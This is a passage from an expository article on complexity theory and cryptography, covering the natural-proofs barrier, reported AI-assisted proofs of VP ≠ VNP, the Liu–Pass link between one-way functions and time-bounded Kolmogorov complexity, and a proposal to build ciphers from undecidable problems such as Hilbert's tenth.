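The second condition means that a random table passes the test reasonably often. The third means that the cipher's table never passes, because anyone with the key can compute it with a small circuit. Repeating the test with fresh tables would therefore distinguish the cipher from a random function in not much more than 2^40 steps. A secure cipher should prevent this, since its output should look random to anyone without the key. The full argument works for any key length and shows that if sufficiently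 strong ciphers exist, no natural proof can establish that NP needs circuits larger than any polynomial, which would rule out one of the most promising ways of proving that cryptography is secure.

The barrier doesn't rule out a proof. Aaronson thinks the VP ≠ VNP proofs avoid it because they end with a diagonalization, which goes through the small circuits and constructs an object that differs from each one. The conclusion applies to that object, not to a large share of all functions, so the second condition fails.

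In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed that the simplest form of diagonalization can't settle P versus NP. Such an argument would still work if every computer could consult the same oracle, but P equals NP with some oracles and not with others.

Fortnow wrote on November 24 that the new technique can't handle the full power of ordinary computation, and that P versus NP remains "far out of reach for man or machine". Aaronson became more optimistic after OpenAI published further results that week. He wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off, according to miho's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*.

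### One problem behind every one-way function

In *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020), Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass proved that one-way functions exist exactly when a single problem is hard in a certain sense. A proof about whether they exist can therefore address that problem instead of every possible candidate.

The problem is to find the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a time limit, such as n^2 steps for a string of n bits. This length is the string's time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity. A string of 1,000 alternating 0s and 1s has a very short program, which prints "01" 500 times. Most strings have no such pattern, and because short programs are so few, fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than 10 bits shorter than itself.

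Guessing that a string can't be compressed therefore nearly always gives close to the right length. Liu and Pass consider the exact length, and show that one-way functions exist if and only if, for some polynomial p, every efficient algorithm gets it wrong for at least a 1/p(n) share of n-bit strings once n is large enough.

To get a one-way function from this problem, let f take a program and its length, run the program until the time limit, and output the length and whatever the program printed. Someone who could invert f could find the exact complexity of any string by searching for a 1-bit program that prints it, then a 2-bit program, and so on until the first success. Liu and Pass show that an inverter that works on typical outputs of f would also work on nearly all strings.

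In the other direction, a one-way function can be used to stretch a short random seed into a longer string that looks random. The longer string has a short program, made up of the seed and the stretching procedure, but a truly random string almost certainly doesn't. An algorithm that computed the complexity accurately enough could therefore tell the two strings apart and break the one-way function.

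An AI that could solve this one problem for nearly all strings could therefore invert every proposed one-way function, at least asymptotically. If no efficient algorithm can solve it that well, that rules out Pessiland and makes Minicrypt's ciphers and signatures possible. But nobody has proved the problem is hard, and the theorem doesn't provide public-key encryption or specify a key length.

### Cryptography from undecidability

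Some limits on computation have already been proved. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop (Section 6), and more computing power doesn't change this. *What AI Cannot Solve* (Zhang, 2026) proposes investigating whether limits like this could support cryptography without the usual hardness assumptions.

One of Zhang's candidates is Hilbert's tenth problem, which is to decide whether a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can do this for every equation. A designer might pick a secret solution, construct an equation it satisfies, and publish the equation as a lock.

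But a usable key has a fixed length. If the secret solution fits into 256 bits, an adversary with unlimited computation can find it by exhaustive search, as it can any secret key with a public counterpart (Section 1). Hilbert's problem is undecidable because solutions can be arbitrarily large, so a search that has found no solution so far can never rule out a larger one.

An adversary with unlimited insight might not need the exhaustive search. Finding a solution of limited length to a Diophantine equation is a problem in NP, like finding a cipher's key. If P equals NP, a polynomial-time algorithm can solve both, even though Hilbert's tenth problem is undecidable. Undecidability therefore can't guarantee that even one cryptosystem based on finding such solutions is secure.

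Zhang acknowledges this gap. The designer of a usable problem must be able to generate an instance together with a secret solution, and the generated instances must be hard in typical cases. If finding the whole secret is hard, learning any part of the message must be hard too. Statements that can be neither proved nor disproved can't serve as locks, because the key would have to be a proof that doesn't exist.

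In the paper's sample cipher, which also doesn't use undecidability, two people share a random n-bit secret. The sender publishes the values of some quadratic polynomials at that secret. The sender also publishes a random string that selects certain bits of the secret, and adds the sum of those bits to a one-bit message. If the secret is 1011 and the string selects its second and third bits, the sum is 0 + 1 = 1, so the sender flips the message bit.

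A theorem by Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin shows that this hides the message if the equations are hard to solve, which Zhang explicitly assumes. A one-time pad would use the same n shared bits to hide an n-bit message without assuming hardness.

Kolmogorov complexity also becomes useful to cryptographers only after they limit how long programs can run. Without a time limit, no algorithm can compute the complexity of every string, because a shorter program that is still running might eventually print the string. With the time limit that Liu and Pass use, a computer can try every shorter program, so the problem is decidable.
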